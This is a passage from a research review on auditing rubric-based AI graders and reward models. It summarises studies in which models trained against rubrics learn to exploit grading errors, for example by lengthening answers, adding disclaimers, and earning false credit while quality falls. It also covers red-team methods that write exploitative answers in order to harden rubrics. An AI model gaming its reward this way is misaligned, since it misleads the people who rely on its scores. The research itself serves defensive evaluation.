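Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, turned human experts' reasons for their preferences into criteria. They studied three uses of AI in programming: completing code in an editor, answering coding questions in a chat, and editing code on instruction. Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs of answers from each setting and explained their preferences in detail. An AI model then merged the explanations into general criteria for each setting. The researchers told it to work only from the explanations, which discouraged it from inventing reasons but also kept it from checking the explanations against the code.

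Separately, GPT-4o proposed criteria by comparing the answers directly, and an AI model merged the two lists. Mittal and colleagues used the merged list to examine 13 automated judges, including two reward models. For each pair, GPT-5.1 marked which answer did better on each criterion. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how much each criterion influenced developers' choices and each judge's choices. The judges as a group differed significantly from the developers on eight criteria. In chat, for example, the judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code, and less to detail specific to the user's problem.

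The method therefore found criteria that an auditor could act on, but the final list mixed the engineers' reasons with GPT-4o's suggestions, so it's unclear how much the engineers' reasons contributed. The engineers were also explaining their own preferences, while the regressions used the choices of the programmers who had asked for the code. On 30 shared examples in each setting, the human annotators' majority choice matched the original user's 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. Some of the reasons may therefore explain choices that the users wouldn't have made.

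Merging comments also removes detail. Several of the final criteria fall under broad themes such as correctness and clarity. If a model merged lawyers' comments this way, "relies on an overruled case" could become "accuracy", which two lawyers might mark quite differently. An auditor can use broad groups to spot a recurring problem, but should go back to the original comments to write the rubric item.

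### General criteria from 70 pairs

Xie and colleagues' system starts from pairs labelled with the preferred answer, without written reasons. For each pair, an AI model writes a rubric that might explain the preference, and a judge applies the rubric to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to a set limit.

This produces many overlapping items, and the system has to choose a smaller set. It converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then adds items one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the coding rate, a measure of how varied the set is:

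$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(\mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}\,\mathbf{E}^\top\mathbf{E}\right)$$

Here n is the number of items, the columns of E are their embeddings, and ε sets how finely the measure distinguishes them. With embeddings of length 1 and ε² = 0.5, a single item has a coding rate of 0.55. Adding an exact duplicate doesn't change the rate, but adding an item with an unrelated meaning raises it to 0.69.

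The system worked through human preference labels in batches of 10 pairs and stopped after 70, when new criteria no longer added enough variety. It produced about 60 criteria under five headings. With these criteria, the language model Qwen3-8B picked the preferred answer 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, compared with 74.4% without them. A reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

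Much of that improvement may come from having any sensible instructions. With a general judging prompt written by people, Qwen3-8B scored 78.9% on the same test. On JudgeBench, it scored 78.6% with that prompt and 75.7% with the derived criteria.

Checking each rubric against its pair improved accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style, but hardly changed it on RewardBench2. With a larger judge, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 79.8% for rubrics written in one pass, 82.0% for rubrics revised without the check, and 82.3% for rubrics revised with it. The corresponding figures on RM-Bench were 86.1%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

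The check can't establish that a rubric captures the real reason for a preference. The item "Discusses the supplier's counter-argument" would also explain why the lawyer chose memo A over memo B, and it would pass. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria drawn from general chat may miss the finer points of specialised fields.

The coding rate could also lead an auditor to discard a useful rubric item. "Cites at least one appellate decision" and "relies only on authority still in force" use similar legal language, so their embeddings could be close together. A filter that removes similar items might then drop the one that separates the two memos. A lawyer can avoid that mistake by looking for an answer that meets one item and fails the other.

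### Adding items while a model trains

A fixed rubric can also become out of date as a language model learns to exploit it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, built a system called OnlineRubrics that looks for new items throughout training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a task and its existing rubric.
2. Generate eight answers with the model in training and eight with a control model, which is either the model before training or the model from the previous step.
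3. Pair the answers, and have an AI model, the extractor, list meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. The extractor turns these into weighted items, and its instructions also tell it to look for attempts to game the rubric.
4. Merge overlapping items, which usually leaves about eight.
5. Score the trained model's answers on the old and new items together, and use the scores to update the model.

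The next step starts again with an empty list of new items. This keeps the rubric from growing indefinitely, but an audit couldn't work this way because it needs the same rubric for every answer it compares.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for filling gaps. Suppose the true value of an answer, U, is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, while the rubric's reward, R, includes only the listed ones. Let g_U and g_R be the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters. Then:

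$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\rVert^2}\;\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_I\rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the probability of an answer o to task x is to the model's parameters θ. The last term adds up the absolute weights of the unlisted criteria. The proof starts from the fact that each criterion is either met or not, so U and R can't differ by more than that total. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns this limit on the rewards into a limit on the training directions. In the two-memo example, the missing item has a weight of 4. Adding it with the correct weight would reduce the last term to zero if nothing else were missing.

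The bound is an upper limit on the distortion. An intermediate line in the proof uses the variance of U − R instead, and shows that an unlisted criterion matters only when some answers meet it and others fail it, as with memos A and B. The argument assumes that the listed items and weights are correct, so it supports adding the right items but does not account for the damage a wrong one could do.

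Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two sets of human-written rubrics. One set covered everyday requests and averaged 10.4 items per task, and the other covered science and mathematics problems and averaged 18.0. The table gives results, as percentages, for the original model, for training on the human-written rubrics alone, and for training with three kinds of added items.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
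|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Plus items from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Plus items from pairs, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Plus items from pairs, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use AI judges to compare answers to general requests, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions. The expert rubric score comes from an AI judge applying human-written rubrics to tasks outside the training set. Those rubrics contain none of the added items, so the higher expert rubric score doesn't come simply from training the model to satisfy those items.

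Rubric items extracted from pairs of answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.6 to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics. After adjusting for length, the gain was 2.4 to 3.5 points, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the difference. The comparison with items extracted from single answers isn't quite fair, because that version's extractor saw only answers from the original model, not the model in training. Some of the advantage of pairs may therefore come from seeing current answers rather than from comparing two answers.

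An AI extractor, o3-mini, wrote all the new items. No expert chose the better answer in any pair, gave a reason or approved an item. An expert might have caught problems in the paper's examples. One chemistry task asks for a synthesis that starts from glyoxal. The human-written rubric already gives 5 points for using glyoxal, and the extractor added a second item that gives 4 points for the same thing. A chemist would notice at once that several other items printed with the task concern a protein in human neurons, though that may be a mistake in preparing the example.

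### Screening a candidate item

A held-out pair can test an item only if its two answers differ on that item, which may not happen often. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, instead have an AI model write suitable pairs. The model writes an answer that meets the existing rubric and the proposed item, then edits it just enough to fail the item. If an AI judge prefers the unedited answer, the item may be useful.

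Some unnecessary items would pass that test. In one example, the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed item requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps leaves only "29" with no explanation, so the judge prefers the original. But a good answer could point out in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

The system therefore runs another comparison in the opposite direction. The model writes the best answer it can while failing the proposed item, then edits that answer to meet the item. In the prime-number example, adding a second step does not improve the answer, so the system rejects the item. The system accepts an item only if meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons.

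DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better of two rubrics much more reliably by comparing answers than by reading the rubrics. In this test, an AI model added a plausible but harmful item to rubrics from three benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 72%, 40% and 38% of the time from the text alone, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. Across nine sets of test pairs, rubrics built with both comparisons identified the preferred answer 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 76.1% for rubrics built with only the first comparison and 77.3% with only the second.

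Lawyers could make the same comparisons. The auditor would take a strong memo that relies on an overruled case, replace the case with a valid one, and ask several lawyers to compare the versions. They should prefer the corrected memo. If the proposed item were "discusses the counter-argument under its own heading", adding a heading to an already clear memo would probably make little difference. An AI judge may not be a safe substitute for the lawyers, because it might not notice that a case has been overruled. *Rubrics on Trial* acknowledges a similar limit with complex code.

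### When to stop adding items

If the auditor accepts every item that passes, the rubric can still become unwieldy. In *Rubrics on Trial*, accuracy largely levelled off after the early rounds, but the rubrics and the cost of producing them kept growing through 15 rounds.

New items can also undo earlier fixes. With the authority item, memo A leads memo B by 10 points to 9. Suppose later revisions add two items worth 1 point each, and only memo B meets them. Memo B would lead again, by 11 to 10. After every revision, the auditor should therefore rescore the pairs that earlier revisions fixed.

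Limiting the number of items would keep the rubric manageable, but someone then has to decide which ones to keep. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured how poorly automatic selection can perform. They used AI to propose rubric items for professional due-diligence tasks, in which lawyers review documents before a transaction. On four tasks not used in development, the system proposed 336 to 478 items per task, which covered an average of 87.6% of the 58 to 73 items in each expert-written rubric.

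The system then ranked its items by how similar each was to its five nearest neighbours, on the assumption that important requirements would recur. For comparison, Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the same items using the expert rubric, each time picking the item that covered the most expert items not yet covered.

| Items kept | Expert items covered, ranking by similarity | Expert items covered, ranking with the expert rubric |
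|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The system had already found most of what the experts wanted, but its top 60 items covered only about a third of it, probably because frequently repeated items tend to overlap. An auditor who picks new rubric items by counting experts' complaints could make the same mistake. Ten comments about missing headings may matter less than two about overruled cases. Counting is a good way to find patterns, but an item's contribution on held-out pairs is a better reason to include it.

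The exact size of the gap is uncertain. An AI judge decided which items matched, no people independently checked its decisions, and the study had only four test tasks. A better ranking method might also close much of the gap. Still, searching the documents in a new way, such as by contract provision or by following a company across several documents, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more items with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. Asking a lawyer to check only the authorities may therefore reveal more missing items than asking for another general review.

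### Items that point the wrong way

An item can separate answers well and still favour the wrong ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) looks for such items by comparing how often answers from a stronger and a weaker AI model meet them. If the stronger model's answers meet an item 50% of the time and the weaker model's 70%, the difference is −0.20. The system removes any item with a difference below −0.10, along with items that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

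Removing items improved the rubrics. During one round of revision, the average rubric grew from 20.6 items to 31.0, then shrank to 26.7 after pruning. The correlation between the rubrics' rankings of answers and the rankings from expert-written rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.395 as items were added, then to 0.408 after pruning.

The test assumes that the stronger model does better on each valid item, which won't always be true. A stronger model might cite eight cases in a memo where a weaker one cites two, making it more likely to cite a case that a court has overruled. The item about valid authority could then have a negative difference, and the system would remove it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve the rubrics.

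In an audit, the experts' choices on held-out pairs test an item more directly. An item with precision well below 50% is probably rewarding something experts dislike. But the auditor should read the pairs before deleting the item, because a good item about valid authority could seem to favour the wrong memos if the experts never looked up the cases.

### Rewording an item without asking experts

Sometimes the rubric has the right item but graders read it differently. Rewriting the item until AI judges agree would take little effort. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this works. They split rubrics into separate clauses and had five AI judges from three companies apply them. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human marks. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses.

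On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, Krippendorff's α measures agreement among the judges, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's τ measures how closely the judges' combined ranking matches the experts'.

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (α) | Agreement with experts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
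| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, but not detectably more with the experts. Agreement with the experts, measured by τ, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so it may have risen or fallen slightly. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set beforehand.

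Some wording problems can be fixed without an expert. For example, an answer meets one medical criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed this criterion because it asked a follow-up question, then marked the criterion as met. Rewording the criterion as "answers without asking the user for more information" would remove the confusing negative and keep the meaning.

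"Relevant authority" is different, because the disagreement is about what the item should mean. AI judges might all read it as "authority about the same legal issue", while lawyers mean authority that is also still in force. An item rewritten to fit the AI judges' reading would produce consistent marks but still accept memo B's overruled case. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they mean. For the liability-clause rubric, the auditor could give lawyers a few memos that cite relevant but overruled cases, and write the item to match their marks.

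## Whether a hybrid audit is harder to game

Adding and rewording items improves a rubric on answers that experts have already seen, but training changes the answers. A language model drifts towards whatever earns reward most easily, so a rubric that distinguishes good memos from bad ones now may pass bad ones later. A hybrid audit, which uses both a rubric and pairwise comparisons, is harder to game only if the tricks that work on one fail on the other.

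In the liability-clause task, a memo could benefit from a grading error if it referred vaguely to "the case law on such clauses" and still got the mark for citing an appellate decision. It could benefit from a gap in the rubric by citing a real decision that is still good law but misstating what the court held, because no rubric item covers the holding. It could also win a pairwise comparison on surface features, by being longer and sounding more certain than the other memo.

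These weaknesses do the most harm when someone optimises against the audit. A developer might train a reward model to match the audit's rubric scores, or keep adjusting it until it passes. Either approach favours answers that exploit the audit's mistakes, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

### Grading errors grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. In each field, a weak AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) marked the criteria in one training run and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) marked them in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-marked the answers without influencing the training. In a preliminary test on medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

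Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. If a model gains credit worth 10 points and the panel rejects 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

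With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of these errors would occur without any gaming, because a judge that scores a criterion inconsistently will sometimes mark it as newly met by mistake, so the rise in the rate is better evidence of gaming than its level.

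Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The weak judge's own scores did not show that training had gone on too long.

An AI model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited marks by cause. In 36.0% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that ask for several things should therefore help whichever judge an auditor uses, but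 it would not prevent most of these errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model in training write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the difference closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking roughly when those scores peaked. But both measurements depend on the same rubric, so this method can't reveal a quality that the rubric leaves out.

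### Answers that win on the rubric and lose without it

Good marking didn't solve that second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained under the strong judge. A panel of three AI models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The two methods picked the same winner on only 27.8% of the 432 questions without ties.

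Without the rubrics, each judge scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, seeing every pair in both orders.

| Average score without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify 12,956 rubric items. Presence-based items, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based items, which check that an answer is free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The remaining items fitted neither group.

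During training, the share of presence-based items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The original liability-clause rubric is similarly unbalanced, since all five items require the memo to identify, calculate, cite, set out or recommend something. Adding "relies only on authority still in force" with a weight of 4 would bring the share of total weight given to avoiding errors to 29%.

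Giving a rubric item a small weight can cause the same problem as leaving it out. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B on rubrics for general chat and tracked its scores on separate groups of criteria. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total score rose. The rubrics included conciseness, but the model could gain more points by adding material.

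Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation correlational. Among answers to the same question at different points in training, those that met more presence-based items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with presence-based scores (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The judges' instructions tied correctness scores to the number of false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even if its proportion of false claims was no higher. Repeating the training with a different balance of items would test the explanation directly.

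### Keeping one comparison free of the rubric

An auditor who had only the rubric scores would have concluded that training improved the medical answers. A better grader wouldn't have changed that conclusion, because the same frontier models were already applying the rubric. The contrary evidence came only from judgments made without the rubric. This is a good reason to include at least one rubric-free comparison in an audit, and to have the expert make it before seeing the rubric, which can draw attention away from errors it doesn't list.

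This evidence is limited, though, because all the judges were AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only the panel's marking of individual criteria with that of medical and science experts, which doesn't show that experts would have preferred the original model's answers.

The judges' instructions for the rubric-free judgment were also far from neutral. They listed the five qualities and included a warning about the very fault that training had produced: an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong should score below a shorter, accurate one. A lawyer asked only to pick the better memo gets no such warning. In JudgmentBench, lawyers mostly chose a weaker answer over an excellent one when the weaker answer was longer, so people comparing the answers might have agreed with the rubric.

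The size of the effect varies too. In the science run with the strong judge, the trained model still won 37.6% of the rubric-free judgments. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical analysis with HealthBench's questions and rubrics, the winner was the same with and without the rubric on 58.5% of questions, and the overall score fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based items (22.5%), which may partly explain the smaller drop, but the model also hadn't trained on those rubrics, so it had less chance to learn their gaps. Each result comes from a single training run.

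Training with an expert's rubric doesn't always end this way. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had two AI judges re-score answers without the training rubric, because the rubric's own score was bound to rise. The judges' scores also improved. But the judges had a reference answer for comparison, which an auditor of legal memos will often lack.

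Xia and colleagues come closest to testing whether the two formats work better together, although they combined them in training. Their preference signal was the score from an ordinary reward model. In one version, they first predicted that score from the rubric scores and kept only the remainder:

$$u = \frac{p - \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top \mathbf{r}}{\tau}$$

Here p is the preference score, r contains the rubric scores for broad qualities such as factual reliability, β contains the regression weights, and τ rescales the result. If p came from the lawyer who rejected memo B, u would be strongly negative for that memo, because its rubric score predicts a much higher p. An auditor could use the same calculation to find answers that experts like less than the rubric scores predict.

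| Reward used in training | Average win rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.4% |
| Preference score alone | 77.1% |
| Sum of the two | 78.1% |
| Rubric plus the remainder of the preference score | 79.6% |

Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone, but most of the advantage over the rubric alone came from the preference score. Arena-Hard, the test used, has an AI judge compare answers, which probably favours a reward that also came from comparisons. The experiment covered one small model and general chat, so it offers only modest support for a hybrid audit in law.

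### Attacking the rubric before a model does

An auditor can look for a rubric's weaknesses before training exposes them. *PReMISE* describes a system that uses AI models to derive general rubrics from preference data, attack them and repair them. For each of 1,000 pairs, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differ. The system then groups similar criteria, rewrites each group as one criterion and repeats the process. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, from which the system chose 20 that had wide support and little overlap.

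The audit then tests the rubric on four properties:

- Structure: each criterion should measure one thing, avoid contradictions and be clear enough to apply.
- Reliability: different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the same criterion should give similar results.
- Preference fit: a judge using the rubric should pick the answers that people preferred.
- Robustness: answers that violate a criterion's purpose shouldn't score well on it.

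To test robustness, an attacking model writes 500 answers per criterion, aiming to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10. A separate model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer is an exploit. The "verified fool rate" is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and are judged to be exploits.

The paper compares its rubrics with those from five other systems, including Auto-Rubric, which Xie and colleagues used to derive criteria from 70 pairs, and AgentEval, which derives criteria from a task description. No source of rubrics came first on all four properties.

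| Rubric | Agreement among judges (α) | Accuracy on preference pairs | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, after selecting criteria by preference | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, after refining the wording | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

The first repair drops criteria that don't usually favour the preferred answer. It raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points but lowered the fool rate only slightly. In the second, a model rewrites a criterion using examples of answers that the criterion wrongly accepted. It might add a clause on what not to reward, or cap the score. The system keeps a new wording only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement among judges on a separate set of examples. This second repair cut the fool rate by about 10 points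 and left accuracy unchanged.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a rubric is harder to exploit because it predicts experts' choices better. Without repair, Auto-Rubric did slightly better than each repaired version on the metric that repair was meant to improve, but judges using it agreed much less, and on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, attack rubrics written for single questions. Each round of their system, RubricArmor, has two steps:

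1. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every item in the rubric but has a serious defect. One AI judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
2. A repairing model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid items have survived.

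The system stores earlier attacks and stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the capital's name, and the revised one also checks its location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time to find out which part mattered. Each time, they measured how often the resulting rubrics scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over nine sets of pairs.

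| How the system produced the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised using an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Full system, with a deliberately defective answer | 77.1% |

Writing out a bad answer seems to help much more than asking a model to criticise the rubric in the abstract. The comparison is imperfect because the version without deliberate defects also skipped the judge that confirms them. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark, so the improvement didn't come from adding many more criteria.

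Accuracy on existing pairs doesn't measure resistance to gaming. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three language models with the rubrics. These models did better than models trained with other generated rubrics on every win rate adjusted for length or style. They describe this as indirect evidence that the method reduces gaming.

A lawyer could run the same exercise by writing a memo that meets every rubric item but would still harm the client, such as one that cites a valid decision and misstates its holding. The lawyer might then add the item "describes the holding of each cited decision accurately" and try to beat the rubric again. An AI could write such memos faster, but a lawyer should confirm the defects, because AI judges may accept a false account of a case they haven't read.

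*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written rubrics can require a false answer. Its tasks call for conclusions that the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full credit on that point for answering 0.0%. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining why no figure was possible scored 36.

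Qin and colleagues found that, across 150 tasks, an attacking model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. For 45 rubrics, they kept the attacks and rubric scores fixed and changed only the set-up of the final check that decides whether an answer violates the evidence. The measured exploitation rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one alternative and to 66.7% with another. Exploit rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The rates in *PReMISE* are similarly uncertain, since human annotators agreed with its checking model on only 72.7% of the answers it labelled as exploits.

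### Gaming the comparison

A serious objection to a hybrid audit is that its comparison half can also be gamed. JudgmentBench's lawyers tended to prefer longer answers, and length, clarity and completeness helped predict clinicians' choices in the study by Elhassan and colleagues. A language model can therefore learn to earn a higher reward by writing longer answers, whether or not the extra content is useful.

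AI judges are also biased towards longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four AI judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the time, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The paper also cites earlier research in which people rated longer summaries more highly.

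Style can matter too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that AI judges' style bias could disadvantage models that use less formatting. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which summarises other researchers' findings, lists a preference for a confident tone even when the content is wrong. That preference would be especially harmful in law, where a careful memo often has to say that the outcome is uncertain.

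Comparisons can't expose a reward model's bias toward long, confident memos if the experts share it. The rubric may not expose it either, because longer memos also tend to meet more of the items that only check whether something is present. Writing a long, confident memo could then raise its score from the reward model, in the comparisons and on the rubric.

### Blinding, matched lengths and undisclosed items

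Hiding the names of the systems that wrote the memos doesn't hide length or tone. The auditor can hide a little more by putting all the memos into one plain format, unless the client asked for headings or tables.

Length-matched pairs reduce the effect of length, the most obvious surface feature. Zarei and colleagues set a limit of 10% of the article's length and had the models revise each summary until it was close enough to that limit. The length difference between winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%.

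That exposed another bias, toward position. When the judges had to pick a winner between summaries of similar length, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. They usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it consider each criterion before deciding cut contradictions between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Randomizing positions and allowing ties therefore matter even more with matched pairs, which are more likely to be close.

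Cutting a memo to match another's length may remove the analysis that made it better. It also prevents the audit from detecting a bias towards length. An audit therefore needs some pairs with their natural lengths and some matched ones, with separate results for each. A few pairs could compare a short, sound memo with a long one that contains a serious error. If the reward model agrees with the experts on matched pairs but prefers the long, faulty memos, it has a bias towards length that an average across all pairs would hide.

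The auditor can also keep some rubric items secret. A developer can't train a model specifically to meet an item that nobody outside the audit has seen, and a memo that wins the comparison through length or tone would still have to meet it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria, which suggests that changing the criteria should help.

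*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea during training. At each step, it ignores a random part of the rubric, so the model can't rely on any one item being rewarded. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining items, which keeps their scores comparable.

With the usual training method, a stronger judge's scores on medical and science questions rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the items reduced the decline. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores were up to 3 percentage points higher in medicine and 7 in science than when all items were used. But much of the false credit remained. In the largest model, with about half the items ignored, the training judge gave credit and the stronger judge did not on 37% of medical criteria and 30% of science criteria, compared with 40% and 37%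 when all items were used.

This supports secret audit items only by analogy, since the items dropped in training return at later steps and the model is eventually trained on all of them. Secrecy also works poorly when items overlap. If the public rubric requires "current authority" and the secret item requires "cases still in force", a model trained on the first will probably satisfy the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran into the same problem and got better results by dropping similar items together. An audit could also hide whole topics, such as all the items on how accurately a memo reports its sources.

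Hidden items also become known over time, because a developer needs to know what went wrong in order to fix it, and a detailed report reveals the items. The auditor could publish the items after each audit and write new ones for the next, as OnlineRubrics does at every training step, but scores from the two audits would no longer be comparable.

### What still gets through

Even the repaired rubrics can often be exploited. After refinement, 36.0% of the attacks in PReMISE still scored highly, and relaxing the requirement to keep judges' agreement lowered that only to 29.9%. PReMISE notes that a stronger attacker might find exploits that its own attacker missed.

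Adding up points also lets easy items make up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this by grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the liability-clause rubric, one group could require that the memo cite an appellate decision, that the decision still be in force and that the memo report the holding accurately. The grader should mark the three items separately and let software combine the marks. Otherwise the group becomes a compound criterion, and the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving credit when only part of such a criterion was met.

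The benefit of having two tests depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose a bad memo has a 40% chance of passing the rubric and a 40% chance of winning the comparison. If the two outcomes were independent, it would do both 16% of the time. If the same features caused both failures, the figure could be as high as 40%. Length probably pushes the figure above 16%, since it helps a memo on both tests.

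Even a low overlap helps only if the auditor treats a conflict between the tests as a warning. If the two results were averaged, a memo that lost its comparison could make up for it with a high rubric score. Averaging would also have made the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment look mediocre, hiding the important fact that judgments with and without the rubric were opposite.

The hardest memos to catch are those with errors that nobody checks, such as a plausible but false account of the holding in a real, current decision. Such a memo can pass every item on the revised list and persuade a lawyer who is reading quickly. Both tests then produce the same wrong result, so the auditor has no conflict to investigate. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by planting such errors in otherwise sound memos and counting how many the lawyers miss.

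## A complete protocol and its cost in expert hours

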